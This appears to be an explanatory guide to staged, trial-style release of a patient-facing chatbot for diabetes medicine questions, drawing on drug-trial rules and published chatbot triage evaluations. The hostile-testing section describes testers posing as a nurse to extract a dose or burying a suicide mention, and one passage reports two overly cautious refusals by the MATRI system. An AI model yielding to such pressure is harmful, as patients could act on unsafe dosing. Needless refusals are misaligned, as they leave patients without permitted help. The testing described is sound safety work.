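# Staged release of a patient-facing AI assistant: first trials with volunteer patients, and monitoring of medical accuracy and comprehension

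## Staged release, and what it takes from drug trials and software testing

Staged release means opening a system to more people, more topics or more independence in steps, and taking each step only after someone has reviewed the evidence from the last one. Software companies release products this way, and drug makers have long tested new medicines on people similarly. A patient-facing AI assistant, a program that answers patients' health questions directly, resembles both kinds of product because it is software and its mistakes can injure people.

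In an invented example, a dozen volunteers, among them a pharmacist, some programmers and several people with type 2 diabetes, have built an assistant that answers adults' questions about diabetes medicines. At a demonstration they ask it 40 questions, and the pharmacist finds nothing wrong with the answers. A patients' forum asks for the link. The volunteers could post it that evening, offer it to ten forum members, or let only a clinic nurse try it. The 40 good answers are weak evidence that the assistant is safe, partly because the volunteers chose the questions, which may differ from those patients would ask. The sample is also small. If one answer in 200 contained a dangerous error (a wrong statement or an omission that could seriously harm a patient who acted on it), a test of 40 questions would still turn up no dangerous errors about 82% of the time.

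The choice would be easier if only clinicians saw the answers. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, a chat window inside the hospital's patient records, is one such tool. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimated that each summary it wrote contained on average 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record). Its users are trained staff who can check its output against the record, and the hospital told them to do so before using it for decisions. A patient who asks whether to take a missed tablet usually has nothing to check the answer against and may act on it within minutes. The volunteers can therefore infer almost nothing from the error rate a hospital tolerates in a tool for clinicians about the rate they can tolerate in one for patients.

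### What drug trials do

Drug makers face a similar choice when a new drug has done well in the laboratory and someone has to take it first. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes four phases.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
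| 2 | Does it seem to work in patients, and what else can go wrong? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it benefit a specific population, and do rarer or later harms appear? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| 4 | What happens in use after approval? | Several thousand | After approval | – |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Most of the drugs that fail did well enough in a first small trial to continue.

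Before any phase begins, the researchers write a protocol. It sets out who may take part, how many people and for how long, whether there is a comparison group, what the staff will measure, and how they will analyse the results. The international standard for such trials, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026), requires an ethics committee to approve any change to the protocol before it is made, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants or, where the rules permit, is purely administrative. It also gives a qualified physician overall responsibility for participants' medical care in the trial. The standard covers drugs, vaccines and biological products, so it does not bind the makers of a chatbot, but they could follow it voluntarily.

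Within phase 1, researchers raise the dose in steps. *Integrating artificial intelligence in drug discovery and early drug development* describes the classic procedure, the "3+3" rule. Three patients take the starting dose. If none has a dose-limiting side effect, the next three take a higher one. If one of them does, three more take the same dose, and the increases end once at least two patients in six have had such an effect. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports an overwhelming consensus that better designs exist, mostly ones that fit a statistical model to the results as they come in. A software project can usefully copy the habit of exposing a few people, checking the results, and only then exposing more, but it has no special reason to copy the rule's numbers.

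EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which covers the first trials of a drug in people, has stricter rules for reviewing data before a trial continues. One person in each group normally takes the drug first, and the staff wait and review that person's data before the others follow. They must also review each group's data before the next group starts. The protocol must include stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance that halt dosing at once, and must specify whether each halt is final or temporary. In trials with healthy volunteers, these rules must at least halt dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or two severe but non-serious ones in the same group. A protocol can let the team extend a review, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment.

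The people who built a product are not the best judges of whether to stop its trial, so some trials have an independent data monitoring board. These outside experts examine the accumulating results at intervals and advise whether to continue, change, suspend or end the trial. The sponsor, the person or organisation responsible for the trial, makes the final decision. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) says such boards are seldom necessary in early studies, but makes an exception when the people running the trial also make the product, as they would in a community project. An outside board can then protect participants and make the results more credible. A proposed replacement, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026. According to the FDA Law Blog, it drops the older language against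 boards in early studies. For the invented project, a board of three would probably be enough: a diabetes physician, a statistician and a patient, none of whom helped to build the assistant.

### What software testers do

Software developers also start small, but they move much faster. In an alpha test, insiders or a handful of invited users try a version that everyone expects to break. In a beta test, outsiders use the product for real tasks. For a health assistant, this means a limited period of real use by people who know the system is unfinished and have agreed to test it. Shah and colleagues began testing ChatEHR with 15 alpha users in January 2025, had more than 150 pilot users within months, and opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers that September. During the pilot, they kept adding features and data sources that users asked for.

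Developers have several ways to limit the damage from a bad version. A feature switch is a setting that turns one part of a program on or off without a new installation, so the diabetes project could let the assistant answer questions about tablets while blocking questions about insulin doses. In a gradual rollout, developers give a new version to a small share of users, say 1%, and compare its errors with the old version's before they raise the share. Rollback, or returning to the previous version, can take minutes if the team has kept the old model, its instructions and its reference documents together. It doesn't help a patient who has already skipped an insulin dose on the assistant's advice. Someone has to phone that patient, so the project needs contact details for the people who use the assistant.

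In silent running, or shadow mode, no patient sees the assistant's answers. *STEP* (2026), which concerns software for reading tissue slides, defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen system runs on live clinical data while clinicians cannot see its output. It cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. A silent trial tests the system on the odd and badly recorded cases that a tidy test set leaves out. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that terms for the practice vary widely and that no formal guidance exists.

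A chatbot is hard to run silently because it produces nothing until somebody asks it a question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes one solution used at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors did their normal work and could ask the chatbot about each clinical decision only after they had settled it. The diabetes volunteers could do something similar with questions that patients send to a clinic pharmacist. The pharmacist replies as usual, and the assistant then drafts an answer that the patient never sees. This would catch wrong answers to real questions, but not misunderstandings or a dangerous third message in a conversation, because the patient never reads the first answer and so never writes back.

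Some faults appear only in real use. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of a Google chatbot that explained people's Fitbit data to them. The team kept three versions: one that developers changed freely, a steadier one for measurement, and a stable one for testers. After offline tests, including a review by clinicians, 15,900 people enrolled over five months and 13,300 used the chatbot. Many testers did not know what to ask, and they disliked having to start afresh in each conversation. The offline tests had shown neither problem. This is good evidence that real users find faults that developers miss, but weak evidence that a beta test of that size would be safe for questions about medicines. The product offered wellness information, not medical advice, and the reported findings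 from the release are mostly about what people liked and disliked.

### Where the two conflict

A drug trial team fixes the product and the questions in advance and puts participants' safety above the result, whereas a software team changes the product weekly and learns from whatever goes wrong. The changing product causes most of the difficulty in combining the two approaches. Suppose a project collects 200 supervised conversations, rewrites the assistant's instructions, and collects 150 more. The 350 conversations can't be pooled as evidence about either version, because a new instruction can alter any answer. The same problem arises if the company that hosts the underlying model updates it, even if the project team changes nothing.

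The EMA lets a drug trial protocol list possible modifications in advance, and only changes outside that list need a formal amendment. A combined procedure can work the same way. The team freezes one version for each stage and saves improvements for the gap between stages. During a stage, it may make only changes that reduce exposure, such as closing a topic or rolling back to an earlier version. After every change, it reruns the offline tests, as Shah and colleagues do for ChatEHR's automated tasks whenever a language model behind them changes. The team also specifies in the protocol which changes send the project back a stage.

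Drug trials and software rollouts conflict more sharply over consent. In an ordinary gradual rollout, the 1% of users who get the new version first seldom know they are in that group. EMA's standard requires freely given, documented consent before anyone takes part. The Fitbit testers opted in and saw a consent screen that described the feature as experimental, which is more than most beta testers get. An assistant that discusses medicines should follow the trial rule until the project knows whether its answers are safe. Silent running also raises the question of consent, since it uses patients' words even though they see no output. Ethics requirements for it vary from place to place. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes expedited ethics review as typical for such studies in the United States, whereas the Singapore hospital's research office classed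 the PEACH study as a quality assessment that needed no ethics review.

A staged release also has to catch rare harms. Software teams find many faults because programs crash and users complain, but a wrong answer about a medicine causes no crash, and a patient who believes it has no reason to complain. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, write that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring after release. The combined procedure therefore follows drug trials in having clinicians read conversations that nobody has complained about and in continuing to monitor after release, as in phase 4. A drug maker cannot withdraw a tablet that a patient has already swallowed, but an assistant can be switched off within minutes, so the procedure takes that ability from software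 testing, along with complete logs.

Exposure to an AI assistant is only loosely comparable to a drug dose. A dose is one number, and toxicity usually rises with it. Exposure to an assistant grows with more users, riskier topics, or less close supervision by the clinician who watches or reviews conversations and can step in. Ten people asking about vomiting while on insulin may be a larger "dose" than a thousand asking whether to take metformin with food. It seems wise to increase exposure in only one of these ways at a time, so that the team knows where to look if errors increase.

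### The combined sequence

Between stages stands a gate, a written set of conditions that the project must meet before the next stage begins.

| Stage | Who sees the answers | What the project needs before going on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope and offline tests | Developers and clinicians | A written list of topics, and a pass on a fixed set of test questions |
| Permission and volunteers | No patients yet | Legal and ethical clearance, and consent from each volunteer |
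| Supervised conversations | A few volunteers and a supervisor | Enough conversations, and no unresolved stopping rule |
| Checks of accuracy and comprehension | Clinical reviewers, and the same volunteers | Errors and misunderstandings within limits set beforehand |
| Decision | The board, the clinicians and the sponsor | A signed decision to widen, repeat or stop |
| Wider release | More people, more topics or less supervision | A new gate for every further step |

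Silent running, if the project can arrange it, fits just before the supervised conversations. It cannot replace them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a plan for introducing medical AI in steps, states that a successful silent stage does not by itself justify going live. Clinicians supervised the trials of AMIE and Mo, two medical chatbots. The checks of accuracy and comprehension (what a patient can correctly restate or do after reading an answer) use material from the supervised conversations, so in practice the two stages overlap. A safety pause, a planned halt in recruitment while the team reviews everything collected so far, keeps this overlap from gradually leading to open access.

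There is no standard threshold for passing a gate. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to set the thresholds together, based on the risk of each use. The *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* plan also requires a named clinical owner and a named technical owner for every transition, a rollback procedure, and a record of unresolved risks.

### Who may decide what

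On its own, a developer community can choose a narrower scope, design the interface, build and run the offline tests, keep the logs, publish its results, and decide not to go further. It needs a clinician who knows the condition to decide what counts as a dangerous error, when the assistant must escalate (direct a patient to a clinician or to emergency care), and whether a particular answer put somebody at risk. Supervised conversations also need a clinician who is available while patients are typing.

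A legally accountable organisation needs to start the trial, apply for ethics review, hold patients' data, arrange insurance, find out whether medical device law applies, and approve each wider release. In a drug trial, these tasks fall largely to the sponsor. Under EMA's standard, the sponsor may delegate tasks but keeps overall responsibility for them. A group of volunteers with no legal form therefore needs a charity, clinic, university or company to take this role, or one of the volunteers ends up personally responsible.

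Stopping the assistant should take less authority than starting it. In the invented project, any of the twelve volunteers can switch the assistant off at any hour without asking anyone, but switching it back on requires a written review signed by the responsible clinician and the sponsor.

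## Setting the assistant's scope and testing it before any patient uses it

The first stage of a staged release involves no patients. The team writes down what the assistant is for and how it could hurt someone, then uses both to decide what to test. These tests can expose many dangerous errors before patients see any answers, though they can't show how patients will behave.

### The intended-use statement

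An intended-use statement specifies who may use the assistant, which questions it answers, in which languages, and what it must refuse or escalate. MATRI, a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, has a short, usable statement (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *MATRI*). The chatbot aims to answer routine questions from vetted guidelines, recognise symptoms that need same-day or emergency care, and keep people engaged with health information. It does not diagnose, prescribe or recommend treatment for individuals.

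The invented diabetes project needs a statement too. Its twelve volunteers have found a small charity to act as sponsor and a general practitioner (GP) with a diabetes clinic as responsible clinician. Their assistant is a language model that answers from approved leaflets on three medicines: metformin; gliclazide, which can push blood sugar too low; and dapagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine.

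| Part | Text for the invented project |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Adults with type 2 diabetes who take one or more of the three medicines. Not people who use insulin, are pregnant or have type 1 diabetes |
| Questions | How to take the tablets, when to take them, missed tablets, common side effects, food and alcohol, storage |
| Language | Typed English |
| Refuses | Diagnosis, any change of dose, insulin, other people's medicines. Every refusal names someone to ask instead |
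| Same-day escalation | Repeated low blood sugar; vomiting or diarrhoea while taking metformin or gliclazide |
| Emergency escalation | Confusion, collapse or seizure; vomiting, stomach pain or fast breathing while taking dapagliflozin; an overdose; thoughts of suicide |

Three medicines and six kinds of question make 18 combinations, few enough for the pharmacist to check answers to each by hand. The team leaves insulin for a possible later stage because including it would also mean testing advice that depends on a patient's latest blood sugar reading.

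People can still ask the assistant about things its scope statement excludes. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, its consumer health chatbot, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people still ask it whether they need to go to a hospital. The diabetes team therefore has to plan a reply for everyone its statement excludes. If a pregnant woman asks about metformin, the assistant should tell her that it can't advise her but her midwife or doctor can.

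### The hazard list

A hazard list sets out the ways the assistant could harm someone, with a severity, a safeguard and a test that could show the safeguard failing for each. The severities below use a four-point scale from the expert review of MATRI. The scale rates the worst plausible harm to a patient who follows the answer as it stands, from 1 (no meaningful harm) to 4 (a critical risk of serious harm or a missed emergency).

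| Hazard in the invented project | Severity | Safeguard | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A patient with very low blood sugar gets ordinary advice | 4 | Danger phrases trigger a fixed emergency message | Written cases, including misspelt and indirect ones |
| Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, passes for a stomach upset in someone on dapagliflozin | 4 | Vomiting or stomach pain on this medicine always triggers the emergency message | Cases with high, normal and missing blood sugar readings |
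| A patient mentions suicide in the middle of another question | 4 | A crisis message, with a second check after the model has drafted its answer | Cases with and without distracting detail |
| A patient doubles the gliclazide after missing a tablet | 3 | Only pharmacist-approved wording on missed tablets | Past questions, reworded several ways |
| A patient talks the assistant into suggesting a dose | 3 | Refusal, with the clinic's number | Hostile testing |
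| The user turns out to have type 1 diabetes | 4 | A question at the start, and a check of every later message | Simulated patients who reveal it late |
| A well patient goes to an emergency department | 2 | Separate same-day and emergency messages | Routine cases, with false alarms counted |

The GP rates the severity of each hazard before the programmers choose safeguards. Otherwise, a hazard may seem less serious than it is because it is hard to prevent. The team also has no data yet on how often each hazard will arise, so it should not lower a hazard's severity rating because it seems unlikely.

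The model's own confidence makes a poor safeguard. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots judged less urgent than they were. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Across 34 models answering radiology questions from memory, confidence averaged about 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm. A cut-off between these averages would block many correct answers and let through many dangerous ones.

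### Expert-written cases with known urgency

In the most direct offline test, a clinician describes a patient and decides how urgently that patient needs care. The team gives the description to the assistant and compares its advice with the clinician's decision. This test can cover emergencies too rare to appear in a few hundred ordinary questions. However, it misses mistakes caused by the way people really write, because clinicians tend to include the relevant facts and little else.

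MATRI's developers based much of their safety testing on such cases. The project is a partnership between Carnegie Mellon University; Nivi, the company that runs the WhatsApp service; the Population Council Institute, a public-health nonprofit that leads the wider programme; and Sitaram Bhartia Institute, a hospital in Delhi. Clinical experts from the partners helped write the requirements and judge the answers.

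A message to MATRI passes through two safety checks. Before the language model writes anything, a program determines whether the message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn. It searches for explicit danger phrases, such as heavy bleeding, and ignores any that directly follow "not" or "never". If it finds none, it scores how closely the message resembles 22 standard descriptions of emergencies. A score of 0.50 or more counts as an emergency, and a lower score of at least 0.30 counts as a same-day problem. For an emergency, the system sends a message written by experts, with no free-form advice. Other messages go to the language model with relevant guideline passages, and the model must begin its draft with an urgency label. If the label indicates an emergency, the system discards the draft and sends the experts' message instead. For a same-day problem, it can add the model's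 information below the experts' instruction to seek care.

The partners wrote 150 patient profiles and turned them into test messages in English, Hindi and Assamese, which made 450 messages.

| Correct urgency | Messages | Escalated | Not escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency now | 135 | 131 | 4 |
| Same day | 135 | 108 | 27 |
| Routine | 180 | 24 | 156 |

MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 messages that needed it (88.5%) and missed 31. It also escalated 24 of the 180 routine messages. Of these 263 escalations, 160 came from the second check, after the model had drafted its answer, so using only danger phrases and similarity scores would have lost most of them.

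The 88.5% figure does not show two further problems. Fourteen of the 131 escalated emergencies received only the same-day message, so 117 of 135 patients (87%) would have received the right instruction. Of the four emergencies that MATRI missed completely, one was in Hindi and three were in Assamese. The 450 messages cover only 150 different clinical situations, so they are weaker evidence than 450 separate cases. The diabetes team should treat a second language as a new topic with its own test, even if the model seems fluent in it.

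### Missed emergencies and false alarms

If MATRI's developers lowered the 0.50 and 0.30 thresholds, the similarity check would catch more real emergencies but also stop more healthy people with harmless questions. Jha and colleagues deliberately prefer false alarms, which is reasonable when the alternative is a missed haemorrhage. But false alarms also frighten people, fill waiting rooms and may lead patients to ignore the next warning.

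Unnecessary escalations are easy to underestimate from a test set in which most messages need care. In MATRI's test, 60% of the messages needed care, and 91% of the escalations were justified. Suppose the invented diabetes assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 need same-day or emergency care. At MATRI's error rates, it would catch about 18 of the 20 and unnecessarily escalate about 130 of the other 980, so only about one escalation in eight would be justified.

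Real routine questions may be easier than those experts devise for a test. When the MATRI team ran 781 past questions through the system, only 17 received one of the fixed messages. Three experts judged 15 of those decisions correct, and the other two were overly cautious refusals. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many emergencies the system missed. Any misses would be among the 764 questions that received an ordinary answer, so someone has to read a sample of those as well.

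A team can reduce the burden of false alarms without missing more emergencies by setting a different threshold for each type of message. Unnecessary advice to phone a pharmacist that day is a nuisance, but an unnecessary trip to an emergency department can take a whole night. The assistant can also ask a question before it decides, unless the patient is already describing a clear emergency.

### How one test produced a 52% miss rate

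A miss rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the testers choose. In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai gave it 60 written cases from 21 specialties. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, for 960 replies in total, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. They told ChatGPT Health to ask no clarifying questions and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

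Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of replies to emergencies (under-triage) and too urgent in 65% of replies to cases that needed only monitoring at home (over-triage).

The 52% is 33 of 64 replies to four cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and none of ChatGPT Health's 128 replies under-triaged them. Pooling both sets gives 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails real patients, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions. One peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues also noted that the 16 versions of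 each case barely changed the replies, so the 960 replies were far from 960 independent tests.

The ketoacidosis cases are more useful to the diabetes project than the headline result. When the patient gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 16 versions. When the case included test results, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 16 versions, often after naming early ketoacidosis and calling some of the results reassuring. The diabetes team should therefore write cases in which a patient with a dangerous condition has a few normal readings.

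The researchers also tested whether the chatbot displayed its suicide-crisis message, which directs people to a helpline. In one case, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 replies when the case contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a senior author who called the alerts inverted relative to clinical risk. Based on the full counts, the alerts seem more inconsistent than inverted. The message appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients with an identified method and in 25 of 128 replies to those without one.

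OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it keeps updating the model. The first objection has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate changed with the format:

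| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Explanation and one letter | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or they could not do one. Two automated judges had to reduce this advice to a single letter. The comparison shows that a team's choice of format can more than double its miss rate, or halve it. It can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because each format drew a new reply, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend letting the model ask its questions and giving it answers the testers have written in advance. The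 diabetes team should do that, and should score the whole reply that a patient would see.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, physicians rated the model as missing fewer red flags than older models. These ratings are the company's own and did not come from rerunning the January cases. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company began rolling out the health feature to US users in July, after a period with early testers. The January percentages should not be read as describing the current product, and Mount Sinai said its team planned to test updated versions.

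### Replaying past questions

In this test, the team gives the assistant questions that people once sent to a pharmacist, a helpline or an earlier chatbot. These people misspell words, leave out details and mix languages in ways that few experts would think of when writing test questions. However, emergencies are rare, nobody has agreed on the right answers in advance, and, as in silent running, no patient can answer a follow-up question.

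MATRI's developers used 781 such questions from Nivi's platform to compare versions of the system with and without the safety checks. An automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, rated the results. The safety checks improved the scores for correctness and for flagging emergencies. The developers also found that the experts' urgent messages existed only in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese could have received urgent instructions she couldn't read.

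At first, the judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave low scores to answers that admitted uncertainty and high scores to fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked Indian guidelines as errors when they differed from what it had learned elsewhere. The developers then gave the judge the guideline passages that MATRI had retrieved and instructed it to check each claim against those passages instead of its training. Jha and colleagues report that agreement improved substantially, though they measure the later agreement differently.

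Three maternal-health experts reviewed 59 informational answers to check the revised judge. On a three-point scale for correctness, the judge's score was within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers, and an expert's score was that close to the other experts' for 78%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.31 between the judge and the experts and 0.45 between experts. The judge is good enough to compare two versions of MATRI, but 59 answers are too few to justify using it to certify a version as safe, and a team would still have to correct the judge's counts for its errors.

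In January 2026 the partners launched MATRI on the WhatsApp service, and from 27 February they randomly assigned new users to MATRI or the existing question-answering system. In the first 14 days after assignment, about 21% of the 14,961 people assigned to MATRI sent at least one substantive message, compared with 20% of the 15,038 assigned to the older system. The MATRI users who wrote sent more messages, so MATRI received 1.57 times as many messages per assigned user. Jha and colleagues say these results are evidence about use and do not establish better knowledge or health.

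The live version also used a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the GPT-4-Turbo used in the offline tests. More than half of the escalations in the 450-message test came after the earlier model had written its draft, so the 88.5% can't be assumed to apply to the live version. Changes to the rest of the system can matter as much as a change of model. In Wind and colleagues' radiology test, how the models received evidence accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family for 8%. The diabetes team should run its final tests on the exact combination of model, instructions and leaflets that volunteers will use.

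### Simulated patients and hostile testers

A simulated patient is a second language model given a set of facts and instructions about when to reveal them. It might ask about a missed tablet and mention only in its fourth message that the patient has been vomiting since the morning. A team can run hundreds of these conversations overnight to check whether the assistant asks for missing facts, remembers them and changes its advice. These tests leave out much of what makes real patients difficult, because simulated patients usually answer the question they are asked and wait for a reply before sending another message.

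*When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients that interrupt to test four models as voice assistants for people recovering from cataract surgery. In one test, the patient changed the subject halfway through an answer about sensitivity to light. All four models then failed to deliver the full safety advice in 30 of 30 conversations. Without the interruption, three of them never failed and the fourth failed 4 times in 30. This is a worst case, since only 3 of the 27 interruptions the researchers found in real calls were of this kind. A patient who stops reading a written answer halfway also misses the advice that follows, even though it stays on the screen, so the diabetes assistant should put any urgent instruction in the first line of its answer.

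Hostile testers try to make the assistant fail. In the invented project, a tester who did not build the assistant might claim to be a nurse and ask for the maximum dose of gliclazide, or hide a mention of suicide below a page of blood results. Testers should also try gentler pressure. In the ChatGPT Health test, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 replies to borderline cases when a sentence played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 without that sentence. Hostile testing finds ways around the safeguards, but it can't be used to estimate how often patients will come across them by accident.

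Each failure is worth retesting with a dozen variants. Wind and colleagues found that harmful errors clustered in a few questions. On the 15 worst questions, 53% to 97% of the 34 models picked a harmful answer without reference material. An average over all 200 questions would hide this cluster, and an average over the diabetes team's whole test set would hide a similar one.

### Clinicians posing as patients

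In the last offline test, a clinician plays a patient, either by typing or by phone. Unlike a simulated patient, a clinician can notice a strange reply and pursue it. A team at the University of Colorado used this method to test a chatbot that asks hospital patients about housing, food, transport and safety at home. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* (2026), an experienced social worker acted out 27 invented cases. A social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician then rated each conversation with PF-HCER, a list of ten yes-or-no criteria covering accuracy, completeness, safety, privacy, bias, staying in role and the manner of the conversation.

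The raters gave the chatbot a "yes" for accurate interpretation in 98% of ratings, but only 69% for safety and 59% for complete data. On safety, they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. The team concluded that its definition of safety was too loose and narrowed it to recognising physical and mental health emergencies. A small project could adapt the list of criteria to its own topic, though nobody has yet validated the list. It could also keep people with a stake in the chatbot from rating it, as this team did with the co-founder who wrote the chatbot's instructions and had a commercial interest in it.

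Hippocratic AI, a US company whose voice assistant phones patients, has reported a far larger pre-release test of its own product in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026). 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all nurses, took part in 306,965 test interactions and flagged anything that worried them. The company's nurses reviewed the flags and graded their severity, and physicians settled the difficult ones. Over four versions, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and the share of advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%.

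The improvement from version to version is a good argument for this kind of testing. The final figures deserve more caution, because the company built the product, designed the test and employed the nurses who graded the flags. The review also began with what clinicians noticed in conversation, so an error that nobody flagged could go uncounted. A test that finds no severe-harm errors can only show that they are rare under its conditions, not that the risk has been completely eliminated, as Mukherjee and colleagues write.

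Patients are also less likely than clinicians to know which symptoms to mention. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomised study in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions from full written scenarios, but only 34% when members of the public typed the messages. Before the trial, the diabetes team's best substitute for real patients is to have some of its own members with diabetes play patients alongside the clinicians, working from a description of how the patient feels, without a diagnosis.

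### The entry checklist

In the invented project, the GP and the pharmacist write 160 cases. The programmers use 80 to improve the assistant, and the GP hides the other 80 from them because cases used to correct the assistant no longer test it fairly. The hidden set contains 30 emergencies, 20 same-day problems and 30 routine questions. The team runs each of these cases three times because the assistant can give different answers to the same message.

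Legal and ethical clearance is a separate matter. Before the first volunteer types anything, the assistant itself must meet these conditions:

- The GP, the pharmacist and the charity have signed the intended-use statement, and every excluded group has a planned reply.
- Every hazard has a severity, a working safeguard and a test result, and no hazard of severity 4 has an unexplained failure.
- All 30 hidden emergencies received the emergency message in all three runs.
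- At most 2 of the 20 same-day cases went without escalation in any run, and at most 6 of the 30 routine cases set off a false alarm in any run.
- The pharmacist has read the answers to 200 past questions, including those that triggered no warning, and found no dangerous error.
- Simulated patients, hostile testers and clinicians posing as patients have each had a full round, and the team has retested every fault it corrected.
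- The team has frozen the model, instructions and leaflets, and all the results above come from that version.
- Someone outside the programming team has switched the assistant off and confirmed that users then see whom to phone.

The limits of 2 and 6 are the invented team's judgement, and another project could defend different ones. A perfect score on 30 emergencies is weak evidence, as are the 40 good answers at the demonstration. An assistant that missed one emergency in 20 would still get a perfect score in a single run about 21% of the time. The first volunteers will therefore need a clinician watching.

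## Legal permission, consent and the choice of volunteers

Before a clinician can supervise the first volunteers, someone has to be legally responsible for the trial, and the volunteers have to know what they are agreeing to. An informal community usually can't sign a contract or buy insurance in its own name, and it can't make the software legally responsible instead. *AI in healthcare*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that a taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales.

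### Who answers for what

The project has to fill five roles before it recruits anyone. One organisation can hold several of them.

| Role | What the holder does | In the invented project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal sponsor | Signs the contracts, applies for permissions, can end the trial | The charity |
| Lead clinician | Decides who may take part, which errors are dangerous and whether a volunteer needs medical help | The GP |
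| Data controller | Decides why and how the project uses patients' data, and answers to the data protection regulator | The charity for the conversations, the clinic for its own records |
| Insurance holder | Holds cover for harm to volunteers | The charity |
| Off-switch holder | Carries the trial phone and switches the assistant off when in doubt | One of the twelve, on a rota |

All twelve may use the off switch, so each can assume that somebody else already has. The rota names the one person who must.

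A GP's professional cover normally pays for the GP's own negligence, not for a fault in a charity's software, and an ordinary charity policy may exclude medical advice. The charity should ask its insurer early, and in writing, whether its policy covers harm to a volunteer who follows a wrong answer from the assistant when no person was negligent.

A community can find a legal home in three main ways.

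| Arrangement | What it brings | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership with a clinic | Patients, medical records, clinicians on duty, a complaints process | Spare staff time, and often any wish to answer for software it did not write |
| University study | An ethics office, statisticians, research insurance | Speed, and an owner for the assistant once the funding ends |
| Charity or company as host | A lasting owner for contracts, insurance and device registration | Its own patients and ethics office. A company also has a financial reason to widen the release |

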